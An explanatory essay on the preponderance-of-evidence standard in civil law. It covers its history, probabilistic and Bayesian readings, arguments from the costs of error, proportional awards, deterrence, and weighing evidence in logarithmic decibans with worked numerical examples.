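# Preponderance of Evidence: Can Evidence Be Weighed on a Scale, and What Are the Alternatives?

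## What does the preponderance standard ask a court to decide?

Preponderance of the evidence is the ordinary standard of proof in American civil cases. English courts and most others in the common-law world call it the "balance of probabilities". It applies to disputes of fact, such as whether a driver ran a red light or whether a drug caused an illness. The fact-finder (a jury in many American trials, usually a judge elsewhere) accepts the claimant's version of a disputed fact if that version is more likely true than not. Lawyers often express this as a probability above 50%. Judges, lawyers and philosophers disagree about what that number measures, and some deny that the strength of evidence can be measured.

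### Burden and standard

The party with the burden of proof loses if the fact-finder remains unpersuaded. The standard of proof is how strongly the evidence must support a fact before the court treats it as true. On most issues the plaintiff carries the burden and so bears what *The Jury and the Risk of Nonpersuasion* calls "the risk of not persuading the trier of fact". The defendant carries it on some issues. For example, a defendant who admits borrowing money but pleads that he repaid it must usually prove the repayment.

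In the English employment case *Morris v London Iron and Steel*, an employee claimed that his employer had dismissed him, and the employer replied that he had resigned. The tribunal said that it found the probabilities equally balanced and did not feel able to prefer either version. Since the employee had to prove the dismissal, his claim failed, and the Court of Appeal upheld the result. In *Some Questions of Proof and Probability*, a lecture he gave as a justice of the UK Supreme Court, George Leggatt (2023) doubts that the tribunal found the probabilities exactly equal, because nobody can measure evidence that finely. He thinks it could not tell what had happened. On either account, the employee had not met the standard of proof, and he lost because the burden was his.

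American courts mainly use three standards of proof, and preponderance is the lowest. The middle standard, "clear and convincing evidence", applies to certain civil matters with more serious consequences, such as some fraud claims and commitment to a psychiatric hospital. It requires a firm belief that the alleged fact is true. Criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Writers who express that standard as a probability tend to choose 0.9 or 0.95, though most courts forbid prosecutors from putting a number on it.

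English civil law has no middle standard of proof. In *Re B* (2008), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, affirmed that the only question in a civil case is whether the fact in issue more probably occurred than not. According to a summary of the ruling by the barristers' chambers 4BC (2008), a court may consider that some events are inherently unlikely, but as a matter of common sense, not law. Some lawyers' earlier view that the standard itself rose with the seriousness of the allegation is "now discredited", according to Leggatt (2024) in *Black marbles, blue buses and yellow submarines*.

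### From "superior weight" to 51 to 49

The preponderance standard emerged after the criminal standard, according to *The Surprising History of the Preponderance Standard of Civil Proof* (Leubsdorf, 2015). References to preponderance began to appear only in the late eighteenth century, after lawyers and judges had started to speak of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. American judges did not instruct juries on the civil standard until the middle of the nineteenth century, and English judges began later still. Leubsdorf also notes that the civil-law systems of continental Europe do not proclaim different standards for civil and criminal cases.

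Drawing on this history, Leggatt dates the earliest recorded statement of the standard to 1768. It appears in a set of dialogues that Edward Wynne, a qualified barrister, wrote to explain English law to people outside the profession. Wynne wrote that when both sides produce evidence, the verdict goes to the plaintiff or the defendant "according to the superior weight of evidence". This rule treats the parties alike and makes no provision for a tie.

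Several treatises of the early nineteenth century used similar language, usually to contrast civil cases with criminal ones. Over the following decades a second formula, the balance of probabilities, became more common in England, and it was dominant by the 1920s. Americans mostly kept the older wording. Leggatt found no discussion of which formula was better.

The best-known English definition comes from Denning (later Lord Denning) in *Miller v Minister of Pensions* (1947). He held that a civil case requires a reasonable degree of probability, but a lower one than a criminal case. The party with the burden of proof discharges it if the tribunal can say "we think it more probable than not", but not if the probabilities are equal, a situation for which Wynne had given no rule. Alexi's *The degree of probability required in a civil case* reproduces the passage, and *Standards of Proof in Civil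 Litigation* counts it among the clearest explanations of the standard.

Neither man used a figure. The first English example that Leggatt could find of a judge putting the standard into numbers is *Davies v Taylor*, reported in 1974. (The Lords decided it earlier, since ICLR's *Davies v Taylor (No. 2)* (1973) records their follow-up ruling on costs in March 1973.) A negligent driver had killed a man whose wife had left him five weeks before. She sued for the financial support she had lost, so her claim depended on whether the couple would have reconciled. Lord Simon remarked in passing that proof on a balance of probabilities means "showing odds of at least 51 to 49" that something has happened or will happen.

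The Lords declined to apply the balance of probabilities to the question before them because a reconciliation that might have happened is not a past fact. A court estimates the chance of such an event and, if the chance is substantial, adjusts the damages to fit. The widow had not shown a substantial chance. Lord Diplock had stated the rule for past facts in 1970, in *Mallett v McMonagle*: when a court determines what did happen, "Anything that is more probable than not it treats as certain." So a plaintiff who shows a 51% probability that the defendant's van hit her recovers her whole loss, but at 49% she would recover nothing.

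Numbers have since become common in English judgments. In 2022 a High Court judge explained "more likely than not" as "more than 50% likely", and a practitioners' handbook on divorce finance now puts the "real prospect of success" required for some injunctions at above about 25%. Leggatt attributes this to the spread of probability into everyday life, through weather forecasts and the running predictions in televised cricket, but he thinks judges seldom have a basis for exact figures.

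### Greater weight, convincing force, more likely than not

The formulas differ in meaning, although lawyers treat them as interchangeable. "Greater weight of the evidence" suggests comparing the evidence on each side, while "more likely true than not true" suggests comparing a claim with its denial. If a plaintiff calls one shaky witness and the defendant calls nobody, all the evidence favours the plaintiff, but her story may still be improbable.

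A widely used American federal instruction combines several ideas in its definition of preponderance. The evidence must have "more convincing force" than the evidence against it, and must also produce a belief that the claim is more likely true than not. Convincing force concerns the evidence's effect on the listener, which may differ from the effect it deserves to have. Another instruction, which Northeastern University (2023) reproduces, requires "an actual belief in the truth of that proposition", despite any lingering doubts. That looks more demanding than "more likely than not", because a person can put the chance of rain at 55% without believing that it will rain.

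The word "preponderance" comes from the Latin for outweighing, and judges have long used the image of scales to explain the standard. American judges have told jurors that the plaintiff must make the scales go down on his side. In the English Court of Appeal case *Hornal v Neuberger Products Ltd* (1956), a judge spoke of circumstances to be "weighed in the scale" when a court decides on the balance of probabilities. Judges who use the Third Circuit's *General Instructions for Civil Cases* (2026), the model instructions for federal trials in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, tell jurors to use common sense "in weighing the evidence" and to give each item whatever weight they believe it deserves.

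The same instructions include the usual warning that the weight of the evidence "does not necessarily depend on the number of witnesses who testify"; how believable the witnesses were matters more. The drafting committee recommends this warning especially when one side has more witnesses than the other. The law also does not rank kinds of evidence in advance. In the Third Circuit's illustration, a witness who saw rain falling gives direct evidence of rain, while a person who walks into court with a dripping raincoat and a wet umbrella provides circumstantial evidence of it. Jurors may give either as much weight as they think right. Weight in this sense is a judgement about how much an item of evidence should influence the person deciding.

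Schwartz and Sober, in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* (2017), counted how often each kind of wording appears in American civil pattern instructions, the model texts from which trial judges draw. They found instructions for 47 jurisdictions: 40 states, the District of Columbia and six federal circuits. In 21 of these, the instructions defined the standard by a probability threshold, "more probable than not" or an equivalent. In 17 the wording was comparative, and in nine it was ambiguous.

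The figure of 17 combines two groups of jurisdictions. Some direct the jury to decide for whichever party has the stronger case, while others only define preponderance as "the greater weight of the evidence", which a juror could take to mean "probably true". In *What is Relative Plausibility?*, a later reply to critics, Schwartz and Sober wrote that only "a small number" of jurisdictions expressly ask for a comparison of the two cases. The survey also has gaps, because some states publish no pattern instructions or charge for access to them. In some places, trial judges do not have to follow the pattern instructions.

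The wordings appear in the survey's appendix, *Conjunction-Problem v. Non-Conjunction-Problem Jurisdictions* (2017). Judges in Florida, Indiana and Nebraska speak of greater weight. In Arizona the claim must be "more probably true than not true". A Missouri party must cause the jurors "to believe that such fact is more likely true than not true", which combines belief and probability. South Carolina's text uses "greater weight or preponderance", apparently as synonyms. There is no single American formula that settles what the standard means.

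### Three meanings of probability

"Probable" also has more than one meaning. Leggatt borrows a classification of three kinds of probability from the Cambridge philosopher Hugh Mellor. The first is physical chance, such as the chance of catching a disease after exposure to it. The second is personal confidence, the strength of someone's belief. Frank Ramsey, who worked out the first systematic theory of this kind in the 1920s, proposed to measure belief by betting. For example, a person who will stake £4 to win £6 on a football result is at least 40% confident of it. The third is evidential probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a proposition, a conception that John Maynard Keynes pioneered in 1921.

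A toss of two coins illustrates the third kind. Someone tosses them and hides the result. For an onlooker who knows only how coins generally behave, the probability that both landed heads is 25%. If the onlooker then glimpses one coin showing heads, the probability rises to 50% because the onlooker's evidence has changed, even though the coins have not.

Leggatt argues that the civil standard concerns evidential probability. Physical chance doesn't apply to a past event, which has already either happened or not. Some English judges have concluded that percentages don't belong at all. Personal confidence is also the wrong measure, because a court's finding has to rest on the evidence, not just on how sure the judge feels. Most defenders of legal probabilism, the view that probability theory correctly describes the strength of evidence and the standards of proof, take a similar position. According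 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), they treat the probabilities at issue in a trial as degrees of belief based on evidence.

### How evidence changes the odds

A court wants the probability of a hypothesis H in the light of the evidence E. Mathematicians write this as Pr(H | E), the conditional probability of H given E, and define it as the probability that H and E are both true divided by the probability that E is true:

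Pr(H | E) = Pr(H and E) / Pr(E)

The order of the letters matters. When someone rolls a die, the probability of a two, given that the number is even, is one third, while the probability that the number is even, given that it is a two, is 1. Swapping these probabilities at trial can be a serious mistake, since the probability that a blood sample matches if the defendant is innocent differs from the probability that he is innocent if the sample matches.

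Bayes' theorem connects the two directions. Its most convenient form for trials uses odds, meaning the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of a rival. *Probabilities and Proof*, an article by an Australian judge, points out that percentages, odds and fractions are only different ways of expressing the same proportion. Odds of 3 to 1 on a claim, against its denial, are a probability of 0.75. If H′ is the rival hypothesis, the theorem reads:

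Pr(H | E) / Pr(H′ | E) = (Pr(E | H) / Pr(E | H′)) × (Pr(H) / Pr(H′))

The last fraction is the prior odds, the odds before considering the evidence E. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H′ is true. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, the odds after considering the evidence. A likelihood ratio above 1 favours H, and a ratio below 1 favours H′. Evidence that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

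The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with a blood stain, which can be adapted to a civil claim. A shopkeeper sues a man for breaking his window, and the man's blood matches a stain on the glass. If the stain is his, a match is practically certain; if it is not, the probability of a coincidental match is 5%. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.05, or 20. If the other evidence makes it only 1% probable that the stain is his, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the posterior odds are 20 to 99, a probability of about 0.17.

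So even though the match is twenty times more probable if the shopkeeper is right, he is still unlikely to be right. Had the other evidence narrowed the field to ten equally suspect people, the prior odds would have been 1 to 9, the posterior odds 20 to 9, and the probability about 0.69. The two jury formulas can therefore give different results. If only the match is weighed, the greater weight of the evidence favours the shopkeeper in both versions, but the stain is more likely than not the defendant's only in the second.

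### The threshold reading

On the threshold reading, which is the usual interpretation of the preponderance standard, a court should treat a proposition H as proved if and only if Pr(H | E) is greater than 0.5. Pr is evidential probability, and E is all the evidence before the court together with ordinary knowledge of the world. Because the probabilities of H and not-H add up to 1, this condition is met exactly when H is more probable than not-H, or equivalently, when the odds on H are better than even.

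The party with the burden of proof loses if the probability of its case is exactly 0.5, as Denning held in *Miller*, but wins if it is any higher. A probability of 0.501 is therefore enough, and Lord Simon's 51 to 49 is approximate. The usual argument for setting the threshold at one half is that a mistaken verdict is equally harmful whichever party it goes against.

The court compares H with its denial, which covers every way H could be false, including ways neither party has mentioned. Suppose a plaintiff's account of a fire has a probability of 0.4, the defendant's account has a probability of 0.3, and the remaining 0.3 is spread over causes nobody raised at trial. The plaintiff's account is more probable than the defendant's, but on the threshold reading she loses, because the probability that her account is false is 0.6. A juror whom the judge asked only which side has the stronger case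 might well find for her.

The formula also doesn't specify what H stands for. A negligence claim has several elements, including carelessness and causation, and H could be each element in turn or the claim as a whole. American practice is divided. Schwartz and Sober found that in 11 of their 47 civil jurisdictions, the instructions direct a verdict for the plaintiff once each element separately meets the standard; in the other 36, they do not clearly do so. The choice can change the result because each element can meet the standard when the whole claim does not, which is called the conjunction problem. For example, if two independent elements each have a probability of 0.6, both pass, but the probability that both are true is only 0.36.

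The threshold reading holds that a probability above one half is both necessary and sufficient for proof. In *Civil Liability and the 50%+ Standard of Proof*, the philosopher Martin Smith disputes both conditions. He agrees with a number of theorists that the standard is too weak, because a court should sometimes reject a claim that the evidence makes more than 50% likely. He also argues that it is too strong, because a defendant should sometimes be liable even when the evidence makes the plaintiff's claim less than 50% likely.

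## Why is the line drawn at more likely than not?

Courts sometimes get the facts wrong, and the standard of proof affects who suffers when they do. A demanding standard protects defendants against false claims but also defeats more true ones. The usual argument for a threshold of one half is based on comparing the harm of upholding a false claim with the harm of rejecting a true one.

### From the costs of error to a threshold

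Let p be the probability, on all the evidence, that the plaintiff's claim is true. A court that finds for the plaintiff is wrong with probability 1 − p; call the cost of that mistake C1. A court that finds for the defendant is wrong with probability p, at a cost of C2. The expected cost of a decision is the cost of the mistake multiplied by its probability, so finding for the plaintiff has the lower expected cost when

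(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

which is the same as

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If a wrong finding against the defendant is nine times as bad as the opposite mistake, the threshold is 0.9, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests might suit criminal trials. Only the ratio of the harms matters, so the threshold is the same for a claim of £1,000 as for one of £10 million. The legal economist Kaplow points out in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that multiplying both harms by the same factor changes nothing, so high stakes alone don't justify a stricter standard.

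Judges have mostly asserted that wrongly favoring the plaintiff is as bad as wrongly favoring the defendant. Justice Harlan of the US Supreme Court wrote in 1970 that, in a suit for money between private parties, a mistaken verdict for one side is generally no more serious than one for the other. In 1979 the Court added that society has "a minimal concern with the outcome" of such suits. Kaplow replies that if society cared so little, one might wonder why civil litigation exists. He suspects that 50% appeals to lawyers largely because no other number between 0% and 100% stands out.

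Leggatt offers a better reason. In a claim for money, the claimant has a right to be paid if her version of the facts is true, and the defendant has a right to keep the money if it is not. Since these rights are symmetrical, the court has no reason to protect one more than the other. However, this argument doesn't account for how much a wrong decision would harm each party. Wrongly losing may ruin an injured pedestrian, while wrongly paying may have little effect on an insurance company.

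Workers raised a similar point before the U.S. Supreme Court in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025). They were sales representatives who had sued a food distributor for unpaid overtime. The company replied that they were "outside salesmen", whom the overtime law exempts, and the company had to prove this. The trial court required clear and convincing evidence, and the company lost. The regional federal appeals court agreed, although every other federal appeals court to address the question had required only a preponderance.

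The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that preponderance is the default in civil cases and lets the parties "share the risk of error in roughly equal fashion". American courts depart from it when a statute or the Constitution requires more, and in rare cases of unusual government coercion, such as taking away a person's citizenship. The workers had argued that fair wages serve the public interest, that employers control much of the evidence and that plaintiffs may have low incomes. In the formula's terms, this was partly an argument that a mistake against a worker does more harm than a mistake against an employer. Kavanaugh answered that the same considerations arise in employment discrimination cases, where the ordinary standard applies, and that courts should not "choose sides in a policy debate". The Court presumed that the two kinds of mistake were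 equally harmful unless the law provided otherwise, and did not estimate the harm from either.

### Fewest errors and equal errors

With a threshold of one half, the court always chooses the likelier side. If the plaintiff's claim has probability p of being true, the court's chance of being wrong is the smaller of p and 1 − p. No other rule gives a lower chance of error in a single case, so none can be expected to make fewer mistakes over a thousand cases, whatever the mixture of strong and weak claims. This assumes that the court judges the probabilities accurately. The mistakes may not fall equally on plaintiffs and defendants, because how they divide depends on the mixture of claims.

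Suppose 100 plaintiffs each claim £100 from a different defendant, and each claim is 60% likely to be true. About 60 claims are true and 40 are false, but nobody can tell which. Under the preponderance standard all the plaintiffs win, so the courts make about 40 mistakes, all against defendants.

Courts could divide the mistakes equally by choosing 60 plaintiffs at random and letting only those win. On average, 24 defendants would then pay money they did not owe and 24 plaintiffs would fail to recover money they were due, making 48 mistakes instead of 40. Tossing a coin in each case would give every party who deserved to win the same 50% chance of losing, but it would produce 50 mistakes. Leggatt uses the coin toss to show that the amount of error matters as well as its distribution. Kaplow adds that if courts cannot reduce the rate at which wrongdoers escape liability, they might be able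 to equalise the two error rates only by deliberately holding more innocent people liable.

Equal treatment of the parties is a different aim, which the preponderance standard does achieve, apart from the rule for ties. The court treats mistakes against plaintiffs and mistakes against defendants as equally bad. In the example, defendants bear all the losses only because the evidence favoured the plaintiffs. If each claim had been 40% likely, plaintiffs would have borne them. Leggatt's principle of equal justice supports the standard in this sense, although Martin Smith starts from the same equality and reaches a different standard. Kavanaugh's remark about sharing risk is also easier to defend as a description of equal treatment than as a prediction that mistakes will fall equally on both sides.

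### Why not award 60% of the money?

A court that considers a claim 60% likely to be true could award 60% of the sum. This leaves more money with the wrong party than awarding the full sum would, though it seems fairer to defendants. The table compares four ways of deciding the 100 disputes.

| Decision | Defendants wrongly pay | Plaintiffs wrongly go without | Total misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
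| Every plaintiff receives £100 | £4,000 | £0 | £4,000 |
| Every plaintiff receives £60 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £4,800 |
| 60 plaintiffs, chosen at random, receive £100 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £4,800 |
| A coin toss decides each case | £2,000 | £3,000 | £5,000 |

With awards of £60, the 60 plaintiffs whose claims are true each receive £40 too little, and the 40 defendants who owe nothing each pay £60. More generally, for a claim worth D whose probability of being true, p, is above one half, the all-or-nothing rule misplaces (1 − p) × D on average, and a proportional award misplaces 2p(1 − p) × D. The second amount is larger because 2p is greater than 1. The gap is widest when p is 0.75, where a £100 claim leads to an average misplacement of £25 under the all-or-nothing rule and £37.50 under the proportional one.

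Counting pounds in this way treats one mistake of £100 as no worse than two of £50. If larger mistakes are disproportionately harmful, proportional awards can cause less harm than all-or-nothing verdicts. Suppose harm grows with the square of the amount, so a £100 mistake is four times as bad as a £50 one. The all-or-nothing rule then causes 400,000 units of harm in the 100 disputes, and proportional awards cause 240,000. The case for all-or-nothing verdicts is therefore weaker when a full award might bankrupt somebody.

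Courts do sometimes award money in proportion to probability, including when, as in *Davies v Taylor*, it is uncertain what will happen or would have happened. For example, Leggatt notes that courts reduce a financial award in a divorce by the chance that the recipient will remarry. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), the organiser of a beauty contest failed to give a finalist a proper opportunity to attend the last round. She recovered damages for losing her chance of a prize, which had some value even though she probably would not have won.

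Medical cases are harder to classify. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a hospital failed to diagnose a boy's hip injury for several days. The trial judge found a 75% probability that the hip had already been beyond saving when the boy reached hospital, and awarded a quarter of the damages for the lost 25% chance. The House of Lords reversed the award. It treated the hip's condition on arrival as a past fact, so the boy had to prove on the balance of probabilities that the hip could still have been saved. The highest court of Massachusetts took the opposite approach in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), allowing damages in proportion to the chance of survival that a cancer patient had lost through a doctor's negligence.

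In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California used proportional awards when a plaintiff could not identify the manufacturer that had harmed her. The case concerned DES, a drug that doctors had prescribed to pregnant women and that later caused cancer in some of their daughters. Many companies had sold it, and decades later a daughter usually could not find out whose pills her mother had taken. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had supplied a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a percentage of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it had not made the pills her mother had taken.

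Suppose five manufacturers each had 20% of the market, and 100 victims each lost £100. Under the ordinary rule, no company would pay anything, because each was 80% likely not to have supplied any given victim. With awards by market share, each company would pay £20 to every victim, or £2,000 in all, which is about the harm its own pills caused. Its overpayments to some victims would offset its underpayments to others. This could not happen in the earlier example, because each defendant was a different person, and one who paid £60 without owing anything got no relief from another's underpayment. The same reasoning gives some support to proportional awards against hospitals, because they treat many patients.

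### Deterrence and the chilling of lawful conduct

*Sindell* shows that the standard of proof can affect how people behave before any dispute arises. Kaplow thinks this effect should determine the standard. The prospect of liability deters harmful acts, but the risk of mistaken liability discourages, or "chills", lawful ones. For instance, doctors may avoid high-risk patients, and firms may compete less aggressively for fear of antitrust suits. Kaplow proposes lowering the required strength of evidence as long as the extra deterrence is worth more than the extra chilling. He writes in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* that earlier economic models were simpler because they considered deterrence alone.

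In his model, a person compares the benefit of an act with its expected sanction, which is the probability that the act comes before a court, times the probability that the court then finds liability, times the penalty. Suppose a slightly lower standard of proof raises the expected sanction for a harmful act from 100 to 110. This deters people who would have gained between 100 and 110 from the act, or about 105 on average. If each act would have done 300 of harm to others, society gains about 195 for each one deterred. The lower standard also raises the expected sanction for a harmless act from 10 to 12, because courts mistakenly find more innocent people liable. Society loses about 11 for each harmless act that people give up as a result.

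The choice of standard depends on how many harmful and harmless acts people give up because of it. If the lower standard leads people to give up ten harmful acts and 100 harmless ones, it is better, because the gain is 1,950 and the loss is 1,100. If they give up 200 harmless acts rather than 100, the loss is 2,200 and the lower standard is worse. None of these quantities is the probability that the defendant in court did something harmful. Kaplow concludes that the best standard could be much stricter or much laxer than more likely than not.

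Kaplow also describes an extreme case in which the law deters every harmful act. The only defendants left would be innocent people sued by mistake. A court that knew this could never properly find a claim more likely true than not, but if courts stopped imposing liability, the deterrence would disappear. A court applying the preponderance standard treats the conduct in question as already fixed, while Kaplow wants to know how changing the standard would alter conduct.

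Allen and Stein, in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof* (2013), object that nobody could collect the information his approach requires. To set a standard for trespass, for example, officials would need to estimate the harms and benefits of strolling across someone's land, parking there with a lover, and dumping clean soil or toxic waste. People would then change their behaviour to exploit the standards, so officials would have to revise them. If judges instead made these estimates case by case, the results would be unpredictable, which would itself discourage lawful conduct.

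Kaplow answers the first objection by arguing that the ordinary standard needs similar information. To know how likely it is that a defendant with certain evidence against him did wrong, a court would have to know how often harmful and harmless acts lead to trials. Allen and Stein reply that real fact-finders need little beyond evidence about the disputed event and a general understanding of the world. This fairly describes what happens in court, but it does not show that the resulting probabilities are accurate.

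Their other main reply is that substantive law already does much of what Kaplow wants. Negligence law, for example, judges people by what they could have known before they acted, which gives them a reason to take sensible precautions. Changing the definition of wrongful conduct often protects useful activity more directly than changing the standard of proof. Stein had accepted part of the economic criticism over a decade earlier, in *Of Two Wrongs That Make a Right*. For deterrence, Stein considered it inefficient for courts to concentrate on what actually happened, because only information available beforehand could have influenced the defendant.

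Kaplow's argument is a strong objection to the claim that a threshold of one half maximises social welfare. It has less force against Leggatt, who is concerned with what a court owes the two people in front of it. Kaplow calls his analysis preliminary and says that the evidence needed for practical recommendations is not readily available, so his model does not support any particular alternative to one half.

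### Do grave allegations need stronger proof?

A mistaken finding of fraud or abuse can destroy a defendant's reputation. Australian law makes some allowance for this. In *Briginshaw v Briginshaw* (1938), a divorce case about alleged adultery, Justice Dixon kept a single civil standard but held that courts should consider the seriousness of an allegation, its inherent unlikelihood and the gravity of the consequences when deciding whether it has been proved. Australia's Evidence Act 1995 still requires federal courts to take the gravity of an allegation into account.

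An allegation can call for caution because it is unlikely or because it is serious, and English judges took time to distinguish these reasons. In *In re H. (Minors)* (1996), a House of Lords case, a 15-year-old girl had said that her mother's partner had sexually abused her for years. A jury acquitted him of rape, but the local authority still sought care orders for her three younger sisters, relying only on her allegations. The judge in the care proceedings was "more than a little suspicious" that the allegations were true, but he was not sure enough to meet what he regarded as a "high standard of proof", so he refused the orders. A majority of the Lords upheld his decision.

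Lord Nicholls rejected a third standard between the civil and criminal ones because judges would have to define it and decide when it applied. But he wrote that the more serious an allegation is, the less likely it is to be true, so the stronger the evidence for it should be. For example, he thought a stepfather is usually less likely to have repeatedly raped his stepdaughter than to have once lost his temper and slapped her.

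To exceed the same threshold of one half, an event with prior odds of 1 to 1 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 1, while an event with prior odds of 1 to 19 needs a ratio above 19.

However, seriousness is a poor guide to prior odds. Baroness Hale wrote in *In re B (Children)*, the 2008 ruling that confirmed the single civil standard, that there is "no logical or necessary connection between seriousness and probability". Drug abuse, for example, is both serious and common. Murder is rare, but it is not an improbable explanation when the police find a body with its throat cut and no weapon nearby.

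Hale also observed that the consequences in care cases are serious either way. A mistaken finding of abuse can separate a child from a loving family, while the opposite mistake can leave the child with an abuser. In the cost formula, C1 and C2 both rise, and there is no clear reason to move the threshold.

In the part of his speech that Stop Injustice Now (2008) reproduces, Lord Hoffmann tried to explain how the confusion had arisen. Some judges had classified proceedings as civil but still wanted something like the criminal standard because of the consequences. Others had said only that improbable events call for strong evidence, and some had confused the two ideas. A year later the UK Supreme Court described the balance of probabilities as settled law for care proceedings. It also rejected the slogan that more serious allegations need more cogent evidence as a misreading of Lord Nicholls,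 according to a summary in LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure*, a guide from a London solicitors' association. That is generous to Lord Nicholls, because although the longer version of the slogan he approved referred to overcoming "the unlikelihood of what is alleged", he had also linked seriousness to unlikelihood himself.

The expected-cost argument does not resolve a difficulty in care cases. A court can act on a "real possibility" of future harm, even one below 50%, but it must base that prediction on past facts that are more likely than not. If past abuse is 45% likely, the court has to treat it as not having happened. Lord Lloyd, dissenting in *In re H*, would have allowed judges to consider such evidence when assessing the risk to the child. His approach better fits the usual way of making decisions under risk, since a 45% chance of past abuse is relevant to the danger. The majority's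 rule protects families from losing children because of unproved suspicions. Hale defended it on the ground that an alleged abuser would otherwise, in effect, have to prove his innocence.

### The continental standard of conviction

In France, judges speak of *intime conviction*, a deep personal conviction that a fact is true. German civil judges must also reach a conviction. In 1970, in the case of a woman who claimed to be the Russian grand duchess Anastasia, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a judge needs a degree of certainty that is usable in practical life and silences doubts, even if it doesn't rule them all out. This standard sounds much closer to the American criminal standard than to 51%.

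Kevin Clermont and Emily Sherwin took these formulas literally in *A Comparative View of Standards of Proof* (2002). They found the continental position puzzling, because a high standard in ordinary civil cases leads to more mistakes. If the 100 plaintiffs whose claims were 60% likely had to reach 90%, all of them would lose, and the courts would make 60 mistakes instead of 40. Clermont and Sherwin explained the standard mainly by a concern for legitimacy. People may respect a judgment more if the judge declares the facts true, not just probable.

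The Italian proceduralist Michele Taruffo disagreed with this reading in 2003. He argued that *intime conviction* mainly frees judges from older rules that assigned fixed weights to kinds of evidence, and does not specify a high probability. Christoph Engel (2009) argued on psychological grounds that the two systems differ less in practice than their wording suggests. People who settle on a coherent account of the evidence tend to become more confident in it, so a judge who at first finds one side somewhat more plausible may end up convinced. German courts also soften the official standard in some cases by drawing inferences from the typical course of events or by reversing the burden of proof. Kaplow thinks it is unclear how standards defined by a judge's belief compare with American ones, and is surprised that the difference has been so little debated.

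## How could evidence be weighed on a scale?

The odds form of Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, whereas a pair of scales adds one weight to another. Logarithms connect the two, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. In logarithms the theorem reads:

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(likelihood ratio)

The last term is the log-weight of the evidence. It is positive if the evidence favours the claim, negative if it favours the rival hypothesis, and zero if the evidence is equally probable under both. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good pictures the scales of Themis, the Greek goddess of justice, with positive weights in one pan and negative weights in the other. The method assumes that arguments differ in strength, which some followers of the philosopher Karl Popper deny.

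Good argues that a measure of weight could hardly take another form. He sees nothing else that could affect the weight of evidence besides the probability of the evidence if the accused is guilty and its probability if the accused is innocent. He also assumes that the final probability of guilt depends only on the initial probability and the weight. So the weight must depend only on the ratio of those two probabilities of the evidence, called the likelihood ratio, and must rise with it. If weights must also add up, the weight has to be the logarithm of this ratio, measured in any unit we choose.

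The rise in probability would be a poor measure of the weight of evidence. It is 25 points both for evidence that takes a claim from 50% to 75%, which triples the odds, and for evidence that takes it from 75% to 100%, which removes all doubt.

### Peirce, Turing and the deciban

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed in 1878 that the intensity of a belief should follow the logarithm of the odds. A person could then add up the independent arguments for a conclusion, subtract those against it, and believe in proportion to the remainder. Peirce thought people often did something like this already when they balanced reasons. Good and the philosopher Isaac Levi both thought Peirce had made a mistake in working out the idea, but they disagreed about what it was.

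Alan Turing reached the same measure independently during the Second World War, at the British codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park. The German navy's Enigma machine used three wheels from a set of eight, which allowed 336 arrangements, and Turing's method combined many small clues to identify one of the wheels. Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, gives his formula for the weight of a clue:

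weight in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

The codebreakers worked on sheets of paper from Banbury, so Turing called a factor of ten a "ban" and a tenth of that unit a "deciban". Logarithms let his staff add instead of multiply. Good, who joined them in 1941, devoted a chapter of a 1950 book to weighing evidence, but he still could not explain the unit's name because of wartime secrecy.

One deciban multiplies the odds by about 5/4. Good considered this roughly the smallest difference in weight that human judgement can detect. Doubling the odds takes about 3 decibans, and multiplying them by 20 takes 13.

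### A worked example

Suppose a cyclist claims that a delivery van knocked her down. The driver agrees he was on the road but says another van hit her. The court starts from even odds and hears three items of evidence.

A bystander testifies that it was the defendant's van. The probability that she would say this is 90% if it was and 10% if it was not, so the likelihood ratio is 9. The van's crash sensor recorded nothing. Since the sensor misses some light knocks, a blank record has a probability of 30% if the van hit the cyclist and 90% if it did not, a ratio of 1/3. The van also has a fresh scrape, which is twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, a ratio of 2.

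| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Decibans |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander's testimony | 9 | +9.54 |
| Silent crash sensor | 1/3 | −4.77 |
| Scrape on the van | 2 | +3.01 |
| All three | 6 | +7.78 |

The odds are now 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. Even odds are zero decibans, so on the threshold reading the cyclist wins with any total above zero. A threshold of 0.9 would require 9.54 decibans, and she would lose. She would also lose under the ordinary standard without the bystander, because the other two items total −1.76 decibans, a probability of 40%.

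The order of the items does not affect the total. The total does not show how much evidence there was, a separate matter that Keynes also called "weight".

### When the weights do not add

Multiplying the ratios in this way requires the items to be independent under each hypothesis. Learning one item must not change the probability of another, whether we assume that the van hit the cyclist or that it didn't. The items in the example may not be independent, because a hard knock is more likely than a light one both to leave a scrape and to set off the sensor.

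Suppose a second bystander, as reliable as the first, also blames the defendant's van. If the two watched from different places and never spoke, their combined ratio is 9 × 9 = 81, which makes the claim almost 99% likely, starting from even odds. But if the second bystander saw nothing and only repeats what the first told him, he would say the same thing whether the claim was true or false. Once the court has heard the first bystander, the second's testimony therefore has a ratio of 1, and the combined ratio is still 9.

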